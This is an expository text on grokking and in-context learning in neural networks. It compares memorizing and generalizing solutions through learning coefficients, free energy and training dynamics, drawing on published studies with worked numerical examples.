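Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The network first reaches a memorizing solution, which stores the answers to the training examples, and only much later a generalizing solution, which computes the rule behind them. By most measures, the memorizing solution is the more complex of the two. Grokking is therefore a counterexample to the claim that learners acquire simple structure first if that claim is about training time, but probably not if it is about sample size.

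### The rule that the network learns

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained it with weight decay on about 3,800 pairs of numbers, 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data and rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000.

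By examining the trained weights, they worked out how the network adds. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network does with the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. For each possible answer c, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One value of k isn't enough, because for the closest wrong answers the cosine is 0.998. The network therefore used five values of k and added up the cosines, which all peak together only at the correct answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other frequencies instead, it improved slightly.

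Nanda and colleagues then tracked the rule as it developed by measuring the network's loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed steadily well before test accuracy jumped. The researchers divide training into three stages: the network memorizes the training pairs, then gradually builds the circuit for the rule while the memorized answers remain, and finally loses those answers through weight decay. Test accuracy jumps in the last stage, when the circuit is already in place. Until then, the memorized answers spoil the network's predictions on new pairs.

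### What memorizing costs

Free energy is a running total of prediction losses, so we can compare memorizing and generalizing by adding up the losses each would incur on a sequence of new examples. A memorizing learner can be modeled as a lookup table with a separate entry for each of the 12,769 pairs. Suppose that under the prior each entry is equally likely to hold any of the 113 answers, independently of the others. Seeing one entry then gives no information about the rest, so the learner assigns a probability of 1/113 to the correct answer for every new pair and incurs a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. After n different pairs, its total loss is n ln 113, the same as for a learner that stores nothing and guesses at random.

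The free energy of a rule grows much more slowly. Suppose the network can express the rule exactly and this solution has a λ of 500, a value chosen only for illustration. Its free energy is then 500 ln n, leaving out the constants.

| Different pairs seen (n) | Lookup table, n ln 113 | Rule, 500 ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 473 | 2,303 |
| 690 | 3,262 | 3,268 |
| 1,000 | 4,727 | 3,454 |
| 3,831 | 18,111 | 4,125 |
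| 12,769 | 60,364 | 4,727 |

The posterior favours no structure until about n = 690, when the learner has seen 5 per cent of the pairs, and favours the rule after that. As the sample grows, the learner therefore moves from no structure to structure, as the tradeoff predicts. Memorizing never comes between the two, because the evidence supports it no more than it supports guessing.

This calculation also shows why a memorizing solution isn't a phase of the kind described so far. The complexity penalty of a phase grows as log n, but the penalty for memorizing grows in proportion to n, because each new pair rules out 112 of every 113 tables that fitted the earlier pairs. Parameters that store one set of 1,000 answers generally don't store a different set. Each training set therefore has its own memorizing region, and no single point on a plot of L against λ can represent them all.

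We can still give a memorizing solution a definite λ if we treat the training set as the whole distribution, with n counting repeated draws from it. The memorizing and generalizing solutions then both have almost zero loss, so the one with the lower λ is preferred when n is large. But the memorizing solution's λ now depends on how many different examples the training set contains. The critical quantity is therefore the training set size at which memorizing is no longer the simpler option.

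A trained network also treats unseen pairs differently from a Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner averages over all the tables that fit the data, and since these disagree about the remaining entries, the average is a uniform guess. A trained network has only one set of weights and can be confidently wrong, so its test loss can rise far above ln 113, the loss of a uniform guess, before it falls. The Bayesian learner's test loss never rises this way in this example.

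### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for correct answers with small weights. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scoring the correct answers higher relative to the others. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If the circuit for the rule is more efficient than the one for memorized answers, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

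Efficiency explains why training leaves the memorizing solution, but not why it reaches that solution first. To explain that, Varma and colleagues must also assume that the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes. They demonstrated this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other correct only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted the strength of each table, which was the product of two numbers. A small starting value made the strength grow slowly, as it does near a saddle. When the fully correct table was both more efficient and slower to grow, test loss fell after training loss. When the two tables grew equally fast, the two losses fell together. When the fully correct table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

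Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A circuit that has learned the rule already answers new examples correctly, so it doesn't have to change when they are added to the training set, but a memorizing circuit needs additional weight to store each new answer. Memorizing should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the efficiency of the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size. They add that if a task has few possible inputs, even a training set containing all of them may be smaller than the critical size.

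To test this, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that the trigonometric circuit produced almost all of the output. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while the generalizing networks didn't. But the results varied a lot with the random seed, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

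The theory also predicted that grokking could run backwards. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs, so that it learned the rule, and then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. Final accuracy changed sharply from high to low with smaller subsets, and the change came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They found similar results on other tasks.

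Ungrokking is the strongest evidence that data-dependent complexity matters, because learning speed can't explain it. The network starts with the rule, so it can't return to memorizing just because memorizing is quicker to learn from scratch. It is also trained on no new examples, which distinguishes ungrokking from ordinary forgetting. Only the number of examples changes, and that changes the solution training reaches.

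Close to the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. In at least six, test accuracy rose late and ended at a middling level, 83 per cent in one case. They call this semi-grokking. It is consistent with their theory, though the theory doesn't require it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing fully, so some of the six might also have generalized fully with more training.

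These results support the idea that the penalty for memorizing grows with the amount of data, but they don't show that λ measures that penalty. Weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on the weights, which affects only the constant term in the free energy formula. Changing the width of that prior moved the predicted switch in the toy model of superposition. Here, both circuits fit the training data almost perfectly, so changing the strength of weight decay multiplies their weight decay penalties by the same number and doesn't change which is smaller.

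The explanation is also incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without regularization. Nanda and colleagues did not see this, but other researchers have, although it is slower and often hard to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour the efficient circuit in such cases. They also note that a sharp transition requires two separate groups of circuits, with none of intermediate speed and efficiency. In a language model, which needs many circuits for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, they expect speed and efficiency to vary widely.

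### Learning coefficients of the two solutions

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* applies λ itself to grokking. It studies a network that adds modulo a prime p. The network has K hidden units that each square their input, and an output layer that combines the squares. The paper derives a formula for λ at each of the two solutions.

In the memorizing solution, the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the output layer adapts to the training labels. The formula is

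λ = ½ · p · min(l, K)

where l is the number of independent patterns that the hidden units can produce over the training examples. Since l can't be larger than the number of examples, this λ can grow with the training set until the width of the network limits it. That is the same dependence on data as in the lookup table and in circuit efficiency.

For the generalizing solution, the formula is

λ = ½ · K · (3p − 1)

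Each hidden unit has 3p weights, 2p incoming and p outgoing. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down to match doesn't change the network's output, so each unit has one fewer effective parameter than it has weights.

These formulas don't establish that the generalizing solution is simpler. With the values from the paper's main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution has a λ of at most 27,136, while the generalizing formula gives 80,896, about three times as much. The generalizing solution can have the lower λ only if the trained network effectively uses fewer than about 344 distinct hidden units. The paper allows for this, since it presents the generalizing formula as a reference value that a trained network may fall below. The two values also aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the hidden weights fixed and the generalizing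 formula lets them vary.

The measured curves are better evidence. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell. During the fall, training accuracy hardly changed while accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. The estimate used only the training data, yet it detected a change that training accuracy didn't show. The free energy formula favours a fall in λ at nearly constant training loss when two solutions fit equally well. However, a simpler, standard measure of the total curvature of the loss also peaked before the transition and then fell. The two measures diverged only afterwards, when curvature rose again and the LLC continued to fall.

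The final LLC also grew in proportion to K, even though networks of every width learned to generalize. The rule's complexity is therefore roughly fixed as the number of examples changes, but it increases with width, which means that a wider network doesn't learn the same small solution and leave its extra units unused.

None of this determines when the network will switch. The difference in free energy between the two solutions depends on n, which doesn't change during training, so the difference stays constant. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses λ to rank the solutions and attributes the timing to the optimizer.

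### Transitions in sample size and in training time

One can study sample size without the effects of training time by training a network with added noise until the distribution of its weights stops changing. With suitable noise and weight decay, the final weights are then a sample from a Bayesian posterior. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) took this approach in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* and treated grokking as a change in the posterior that depends on the number of examples, the noise or the width of the network.

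In physics, a first-order transition is a jump between two distinct states, such as vapour and water. Near the transition, both can coexist, as when droplets form in vapour. Rubin and colleagues found a similar mixture in networks with about 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The target was the sum of a linear function and a smaller cubic function along the same input direction. Lowering the noise, which has an effect similar to adding data, had little effect on the cubic part until the noise variance fell to about 0.18, when the networks began to learn it. Some hidden units aligned with the target direction, while the rest continued to fluctuate around zero alignment. The theory predicts that all of them align with still more data. The transition became sharper as they scaled up the networks and the data together.

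They calculate that a network of the same type with fixed random features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, over a hundred times as many. The trained networks needed fewer because they had already found the right direction from the linear part.

Rubin and colleagues' theory has no memorizing solution, however. It replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. The theory can explain why a network acquires a feature suddenly as data accumulate, but not why the network memorizes first. Rubin and colleagues rely on separate experiments with finite datasets for evidence of that difference in error.

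Rubin and colleagues trace sudden transitions of this kind to work in the statistical physics of learning by Gardner and Derrida (1988), Györgyi (1990), and Seung and colleagues (1992). Györgyi described a jump to perfect generalization in a network whose weights could take only two values. Žunkovič and Ilievski point out in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) that this older theory derived a first-order transition only for discrete weights. For continuous weights, it usually predicted that test error would decline gradually, as a power law in the number of examples. Rubin and colleagues obtained a jump with continuous weights, in networks where both layers are trained.

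A delay in training time can have an entirely different cause. In Žunkovič and Ilievski's simplest model, the task is to separate positive numbers from negative ones, and every example is at least ε from zero. The model has a single parameter, a threshold, which gradient descent moves exponentially towards a final value near zero. Suppose the smallest positive training example is 0.5 and ε is 0.05. Training error reaches zero once the threshold drops below 0.5, but test error only once it drops below 0.05. The drop from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 2.3 units of time if the final value is 0, but 6.1 units if it is 0.049, because the threshold slows down as it approaches its final value.

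This model reaches perfect test accuracy after a delay, although its complexity stays the same. It has one parameter and a quadratic loss, so λ is 1/2 throughout. Žunkovič and Ilievski classify the transition as second-order, meaning the test error falls continuously to zero instead of jumping. So a delayed rise in accuracy is not enough to show that a network has moved from a complex solution to a simple one.

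### Slow features

A network may also memorize first because its layers learn at different speeds. Tian (2025) analysed this in two-layer networks in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. At the start of training, the hidden units respond to their inputs at random. If there are enough of them, the output layer can combine these random responses to fit the labels of the training pairs, but its answers for other pairs are useless.

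Meanwhile, the hidden layer's gradient passes through the output weights, which are random at first, so the gradient is mostly noise. Once the output layer has fitted the labels, the gradient contains a useful signal about how each hidden unit's responses relate to the labels. Training then changes each unit's weights to strengthen that relation. For modular addition with squared activations, Tian proves that a unit's weights can settle only into waves of a single frequency, the same kind of feature that Nanda and colleagues found.

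The useful signal at this point is roughly proportional to the weight decay, because without weight decay the output layer could fit the labels perfectly and leave no error to pass back. In an experiment with addition modulo 71, a network learned to generalize with weight decay but not without it.

Tian argues that the memorizing stage has to come first because it supplies the signal the hidden layer learns from. But his experiments suggest that this stage can be much shorter. If the output weights start at zero instead of random values, the gradient is informative from the first few steps and the hidden layer learns sooner. In deeper networks with little data, this reduced training from about 1,000 passes to 100 in some cases. Changing the starting weights doesn't change the loss or λ of any solution, so the length of the delay can't depend on complexity alone.

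Complexity still matters in this account. For a modulus of M, the rule needs at most 2M − 2 hidden units, or 224 for M = 113, while memorizing each pair with its own unit would take M², or 12,769. The amount of data also determines which features are stable. Tian proves that on the order of M log M examples are enough to keep the single-frequency features stable. For M = 113, M log M is about 534, which must be multiplied by an unknown constant. The required share of all pairs shrinks as M grows, and his experiments confirmed this trend. With too few examples, units settle on features that fit only the training pairs. Tian uses this to explain ungrokking as a change in the loss surface when examples are removed.

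Near the boundary, the optimizer's settings can determine whether a network learns the rule or memorizes. With M = 127 and 20 per cent of the pairs, networks trained with Adam learned the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but ended up memorizing at 0.005.

### Noise and barriers

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that a network stays in a poor solution until random noise in its gradients carries it over a barrier. They studied three-layer linear networks. Without weight decay, a network that hasn't learned a component is near a saddle. Weight decay can turn that saddle into a shallow valley, so the component can't start to grow unless noise gives it a large enough push.

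Their data had two components of similar strength. When they started a network with only the stronger one learned, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data and then quickly learned the other. In a version with only 25 training examples, test error remained well above training error for about 1,500 passes and then dropped close to it. A linear network can't memorize this noisy data, so the delay resembled grokking without involving a memorizing solution.

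This theory faces two difficulties as an account of ordinary grokking. Ordinary grokking begins from random weights, but Ersoy and Wiesner started their networks inside the poor solutions. A network that started from random weights found the best solution in about ten passes. The noise in their theory also comes from computing gradients on small batches. Nanda and colleagues removed this noise by using the whole training set at every step, and their networks still showed grokking.

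The height of the barrier is uncertain too. Ersoy and Wiesner infer an effective barrier of 0.15 from the escape times, which is about fifty times the height they calculated along the easiest route. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in parameter space. They also report that another group looked for the kind of barrier that Rubin and colleagues' analogy implies, found none, and instead compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

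### How long the delay lasts

If data-dependent complexity drives the move from memorizing to generalizing, more data should shorten the delay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured this with 384 combinations of task, width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. The networks had two hidden layers and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those runs, Kataria fitted the number of steps they took by a product of powers:

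| Change | Steps to generalization divided by |
|---|---|
| Twice the data | 4.1 |
| Twice the weight decay | 1.6 |
| Twice the learning rate | 1.4 |
| Twice the width | 1.2 |

The formula explains 73 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps. More data helped most, as the efficiency account predicts. But slow feature learning predicts this too, since additional examples make the rule's features more stable, so we can't use the fit to choose between them. In all 14 runs where Kataria tracked the size of the weights, they shrank between memorization and generalization, to a median of 42 per cent of their earlier size. This is consistent with a move to a more efficient circuit under weight decay.

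Doubling the width barely changed how soon Kataria's networks generalized, which is harder to reconcile with λ as the driving force. In the quadratic networks, the final LLC was proportional to width, so differences in λ between solutions might also grow with width. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of network have different activations and depths.

The formula also can't hold near the critical dataset size, because a power law has no threshold below which the network never generalizes. Kataria's smallest training sets contained 30 per cent of the pairs. Extended down to 1,500 pairs, the formula predicts a wait only about seven times as long as at 3,800. Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed around 10,000 passes with 3,800 pairs, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' needed millions with between 1,500 and 2,050. Differences in the networks and their settings could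 account for part of this gap.

Kataria conjectures a threshold for weight decay. Nearly all runs generalized at a weight decay of 1 or higher, and fewer than 60 per cent did at 0.1. Many runs still generalized below the proposed threshold, and those that failed might have generalized after 150,000 steps.

The evidence therefore best supports complexity as an explanation of which solution the network ends up with, and ungrokking shows that this outcome depends on the amount of data. Which solution appears first depends on which one gradient descent can build faster. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the delay before generalization disappeared when both circuits grew at the same speed. These accounts don't require the memorizing solution to be faster on every task, and some transformers generalize first and memorize later.

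## Why do some transformers generalize first and memorize later?

Some transformers generalize early in training and memorize later, the opposite of the order in grokking. The best-understood case is in-context linear regression, which Hoogland and colleagues' regression model was trained to do. That network had to infer the weights linking x to y from a series of example pairs, and every series had a new set of weights, called a task. If the tasks instead come from a fixed pool of M, a network can either estimate the weights from the example pairs or memorize the pool and identify which task the pairs came from. The best strategy of each kind has an exact formula, so researchers can check which one a network is using.

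Aaditya Singh and colleagues drew attention to this order in 2023. They trained transformers to classify items using labelled examples in the input, and found that the networks gradually switched to memorized labels and lost the ability to handle new ones. In the same year, Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of tasks in the training pool for linear regression, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. With up to about 64 tasks, their transformer matched the memorizing strategy and couldn't solve new tasks, but it could when the pool was large enough. In 2024, Panwar and colleagues noticed that for pools of intermediate size, performance on new tasks first improves and then gets worse during training.

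### The two strategies

Let σ² be the variance of the noise in y. The generalizing strategy is ridge regression, which estimates the weights as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X is the table of x values seen so far, Y is the list of matching y values, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero. The memorizing strategy gives each task t in the pool a score of

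exp(−(sum of squared errors of t on the pairs so far) / 2σ²)

and uses the average of the M tasks, weighted by their scores.

Suppose x is a single number, so that a task is a slope, and the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.125 and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 0.8/1.125, or 0.71. The memorizing strategy gives the slope 1 about 360,000 times as much weight as −1, so its estimate is almost exactly 1. If the task comes from the pool, the memorizing strategy has the right answer after one pair. But if the true slope is 0.3, ridge regression gets closer to 0.3 as more pairs arrive, while the memorizing strategy settles on 1.

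Both strategies make Bayesian estimates of the task. Ridge regression assumes that tasks follow a bell curve, the distribution from which the experimenters drew the pool, while the memorizing strategy assumes that only the M tasks in the pool exist. The second assumption is true during training, so no strategy has a lower average loss on the training distribution than memorizing. This leaves the question of why a network would ever learn to generalize.

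### What the tradeoff predicts

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains this order with the free energy formula. A network that memorizes has to store all M tasks in the pool, so its λ should grow with M, whereas the λ of ridge regression doesn't depend on the pool. The loss gap between the two strategies shrinks as M grows, because a larger pool of random tasks more closely resembles a normal distribution.

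For a very small pool, memorizing should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should learn to memorize from the start. For an intermediate pool, memorizing should be more accurate but more complex, so the network should approach ridge regression first and memorize later. For a large pool, memorizing adds a lot of complexity for a small gain in accuracy. This makes the critical sample size so high that the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

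The theory fits this case better than it fits grokking. The two strategies differ in population loss on the training distribution. The network also sees each series only once, so the number of examples grows with training time.

### Twenty-four pool sizes

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, each on a pool of between 1 and 32,768 tasks or on an unlimited supply. Each task had eight weights and each series had 16 pairs. The pools were nested, so every network trained on the same first task. Training lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 series per step. The step with the lowest loss on new tasks marks when a network began to move away from ridge regression, if it ever did.

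| Pool size M | Course of training | Step with lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Straight to memorizing | 0–40 |
| 6–8 | To memorizing, with a partial dip in the loss on new tasks | 1,360–1,860 |
| 16–128 | Ridge regression, then memorizing | 2,570–14,700 |
| 182–256 | Ridge regression, then partway to memorizing | 24,900–29,700 |
| 362 and above | Ridge regression to the end | 28,300–150,000 |

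They also compared the networks' predictions on 512 series from the shared task, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which measurements vary most. The second direction separated ridge regression from memorizing, although the analysis had no information about either strategy. For intermediate pools, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to memorizing. The method can also produce such bends from a random walk, and the two main directions accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variation. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same points.

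The LLC of the trained networks provides a test of the explanation. For small pools, where the networks ended up memorizing, the estimated LLC rose with M. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where networks began to generalize first. This match supports the explanation because the training results did not guarantee it.

Above M = 32, however, the estimate for memorizing networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because these networks only approximate the memorizing strategy. The estimates therefore can't explain why the turning point moved from step 3,180 at M = 32 to step 14,700 at M = 128, so the shrinking loss gap is the remaining explanation for the delay. For pools above the threshold, no network ever memorized, so there was no memorizing solution to measure the LLC of. The claim that memorizing is much more complex for large pools is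 therefore untested.

During training, the estimated LLC jumped near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate pools, as it should if the network switches to a more complex solution. For larger intermediate pools, the jump was weak or absent. By then the LLC was falling in all the networks, much as it did in the late stages of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, and this decline may have hidden any rise.

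### The timing

Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the order, and a rough calculation shows why it would fail to predict the timing. At M = 64, the network began to diverge from ridge regression at step 9,200, after training on about 9.4 million series. For the formula to give a critical sample size that large, the rise in λ would have to be about 590,000 times the fall in loss. Memorizing the 64 tasks lowers the average squared error by at least 1, because a network that has memorized them can identify the task after two or three pairs, while ridge regression needs about eight. So λ would have to rise by at least 590,000, almost half the largest value possible for this network. That seems far too much for memorizing 64 tasks, which consist of only 512 numbers.

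If memorizing raised λ by 1,000, the posterior would switch after about 9,000 series, or nine training steps. The constant terms would have to differ by millions to explain the delay. The delay must therefore come mostly from gradient descent, which needs far more examples to build the memorizing solution than a Bayesian learner would need to prefer it.

The learning rate rose steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps, and every network that switched from ridge regression to memorizing did so in that period. Part of the apparent effect of M on the timing of the switch may therefore also depend on how large the training steps were at each point.

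### Why some networks never memorize

Memorizing has the lower loss for any finite pool of tasks, so a Bayesian learner with enough data should always end up memorizing. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks didn't, and they don't seem to have simply run out of training time. At M = 362, the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 28,300, and more than 120,000 steps later the network still hadn't moved to memorizing.

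Raventós and colleagues called such networks non-Bayesian because they fail to use the prior that matches the pool. Carroll and colleagues instead attribute the failure to training, and consider several causes without choosing between them. The network may be too small to represent an accurate memorizing solution for such a pool, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. It may need much more training. Or it may lose the ability to change, since the threshold roughly coincides with the general fall in the LLC, when many internal weights may be shrinking to zero.

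### A formula with three fitted numbers

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to predict the network's outputs as well as the order. They treat a transformer in training as a learner that divides its belief between the two strategies, and its output as the average of their predictions, weighted by that belief. After T training steps, the log of the odds in favour of memorizing is

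γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss on the training distribution, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each strategy as a program, compressed it with any data it needs, and took the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorizing program needs a table of all M tasks, so its file grows with M. ΔK is the difference between the two sizes after each is raised to a power β.

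The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the trained networks. A positive α means that evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. Suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10. The odds are then even at step 10,000. The posterior probability of memorizing is 0.7 per cent at step 2,500 and 99.3 per cent at step 22,500. If a larger pool doubled ΔK and left ΔL unchanged, the odds would not be even until step 40,000.

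Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression and two other tasks. In one, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. It can generalize by counting the balls of each type and adding one to each count, or memorize by working out which of M known urns the balls came from. In the other task, the network classifies a noisy item, either by copying the label of a matching item in the input or by recalling the item from training.

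They varied the network's width, the input length and the task dimension, which gave 72 settings. In each setting, they trained networks on eleven pool sizes from 4 to 4,096. They fitted the three numbers on 80 per cent of the combinations of pool size and training step and held back the rest. On average, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. It agreed with 92 per cent of their classifications, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. Without α, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity too heavily.

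The fit is impressive, but it doesn't support λ in particular. The penalty ΔK is fixed for a given pool, so it behaves like a constant term in the free energy, whereas λ log n grows with n. Compressed program size also differs from λ, which depends on how a particular network implements the strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorize more readily, and their formula accounts for this only through a smaller fitted β. They regard the link between program size and a strategy's complexity for the network as a crucial limitation, and suggest measures like the LLC as a possible improvement.

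The measure failed in three of the classification settings. For small pools, the two programs compressed to about the same size, yet the networks clearly tended to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing program's size by five in those settings, and the formula then worked well.

### How much of this is prediction?

The two strategies were known before either study began. Raventós and colleagues had already written down the formulas for regression and shown that trained networks match one or the other, and transient generalization was also known. The theory had to explain why two known solutions appear in a known order, which is much easier than finding the solutions in advance.

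The held-back data in Wurgaft and colleagues' test are a weaker check on the formula than they might seem. Each held-back point lies among fitted points from the same set of runs, so the formula has to fill gaps in a smooth surface. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted α, β and γ separately for each of the 72 combinations, so the test doesn't show whether values from one setting would work in another. Still, the formula needs only three fitted numbers for a whole surface, while an earlier method that fitted the mixture of strategies separately at every point would have needed over 900 for many of the combinations.

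The formula also made the riskier prediction that the time at which memorizing overtakes generalizing grows more than proportionally with the size of the pool. To test this on the urns, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. It did grow that way, but the last two crossings departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula allowed.

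These runs used a learning rate that declined over time. With a constant rate, the networks often stopped partway to memorizing. Small changes in the schedule also mattered. In regression, the networks followed the predicted course when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak, but not when it took 5,000. The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, before the network resembles any mixture of the two strategies. It therefore predicts the order of the strategies better than their timing.

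### Strategies that compete or cooperate

Other researchers explain the same order without appealing to complexity. Carroll and colleagues describe a simplified model by Nguyen and Reddy in which the network develops in-context learning faster than it memorizes labels, and regularization aimed at the in-context mechanism later weakens it. Bryan Chan and colleagues propose that in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes, but loses that advantage once the network has seen enough examples of them.

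The strategies may also help each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a task that a network can solve either from the context or from memory. Their networks showed in-context learning before settling on a hybrid of the two strategies. The researchers attribute the appearance of in-context learning partly to cooperation between the strategies. The free energy formula scores each solution by its own loss and complexity, so it has no term for one solution making another easier to reach.

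Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve competing solutions. They analysed kernel regression, a method that combines a fixed set of features and learns only how much of each to use. With more data, it learns polynomial terms of increasing degree. On in-context regression, it first learns the average of the training tasks. By the time it has learned the terms of degree three, it is close to ridge regression. Degree three is expected because the simplest estimate from context multiplies the new x by the sum of the earlier products of x and y, so each term is a product of three inputs. Terms of higher degree then pull its predictions towards individual tasks in the training pool.

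On this account, the generalizing solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. Kernel regression has fixed features, so it can't build a separate circuit for each strategy, yet it still generalizes first and memorizes later as the sample size grows. The order in which it learns resembles the distributional simplicity bias, since each higher degree adds higher-order statistics of the pool.

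Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on transformers by removing higher-order statistics from the pool while keeping the number of tasks the same. This substantially delayed memorization. They conclude that the timing of memorization depends on how closely the pool resembles a bell curve, not on how many tasks it contains. Under the loss–complexity account, the delay would have to come from a change in the loss gap or in how much complexity each stored task adds, because the number of tasks was fixed.

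The competition and capacity accounts may each be right about a different boundary. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before, according to a rule drawn from a pool of M rules. All the networks began by predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol. Networks trained on small pools then memorized, while those trained on larger pools abruptly learned to estimate the rule from pairs of neighbouring symbols in the input. This abrupt change came after the same number of steps whatever the pool size. Gibson and colleagues attribute this first boundary, between small and larger pools, to a race between two circuits. If the memorizing circuit forms before the generalizing one, the network never generalizes well.

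They also found evidence of a second, higher boundary. Below it, a network that has learned to generalize eventually memorizes. The wait grows roughly as one over the square of the distance to the boundary, so halving the distance makes the wait four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such boundary as long as memorizing keeps a real advantage in loss. They found that networks in regression were still drifting towards memorizing at pool sizes where generalization seemed stable. The slow crossings in their longest runs fit both views. Gibson and colleagues trace the second boundary to the network's capacity to encode the rules and retrieve the right one. They propose that above this boundary the network keeps the simpler, less accurate solution however long it trains.

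## Can a network stay with a shortcut for good?

Transformers trained on large pools of regression tasks kept the simpler, less accurate solution until training ended, and that solution was the one that generalized. In other cases the simpler solution is a shortcut, a rule that works on most or all of the training data but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. For example, a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds can do well by looking at the background, because most water birds appear in front of water, but it then gets a duck on a lawn wrong.

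Two problems, which need different remedies, might keep such a network from ever learning to use the bird itself. If every water bird in the training data is in front of water and every land bird is on land, the loss doesn't favour the intended rule over the shortcut. If the data include some ducks on lawns, a better solution exists, but gradient descent may fail to find it.

### Data that can't separate the rules

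If both rules fit every training example equally well, the posterior favours the simpler one, and more data of the same kind makes it favour that rule more strongly. Suppose the intended rule's λ is higher by 10. Ignoring the constants, the shortcut's free energy is lower by 46 at n = 100 and by 92 at n = 10,000. Testing on held-out examples from the same source won't reveal that the network uses the shortcut, because, as Levine points out, the two rules agree on those examples too. If the intended rule is simpler, the posterior favours it for the same reason, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it is simpler.

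Now suppose the shortcut fails on 1 per cent of the examples, and each failure costs 1 nat, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. The difference in loss is then 0.01 per example. The ratio of the rise in λ to the fall in loss is 10/0.01 = 1,000, and the posterior switches to the intended rule near n = 9,100. Rarer exceptions delay the switch:

| Share of examples on which the shortcut fails | Critical sample size | Exceptions seen by then |
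|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9,100 | 91 |
| 0.1 per cent | 117,000 | 117 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1.4 million | 142 |
| None | No switch | 0 |

The number of exceptions needed is 10 log n, which hardly changes when n grows more than a hundredfold. A developer who deliberately adds about a hundred exceptions can therefore achieve as much as one who collects a million more ordinary examples.

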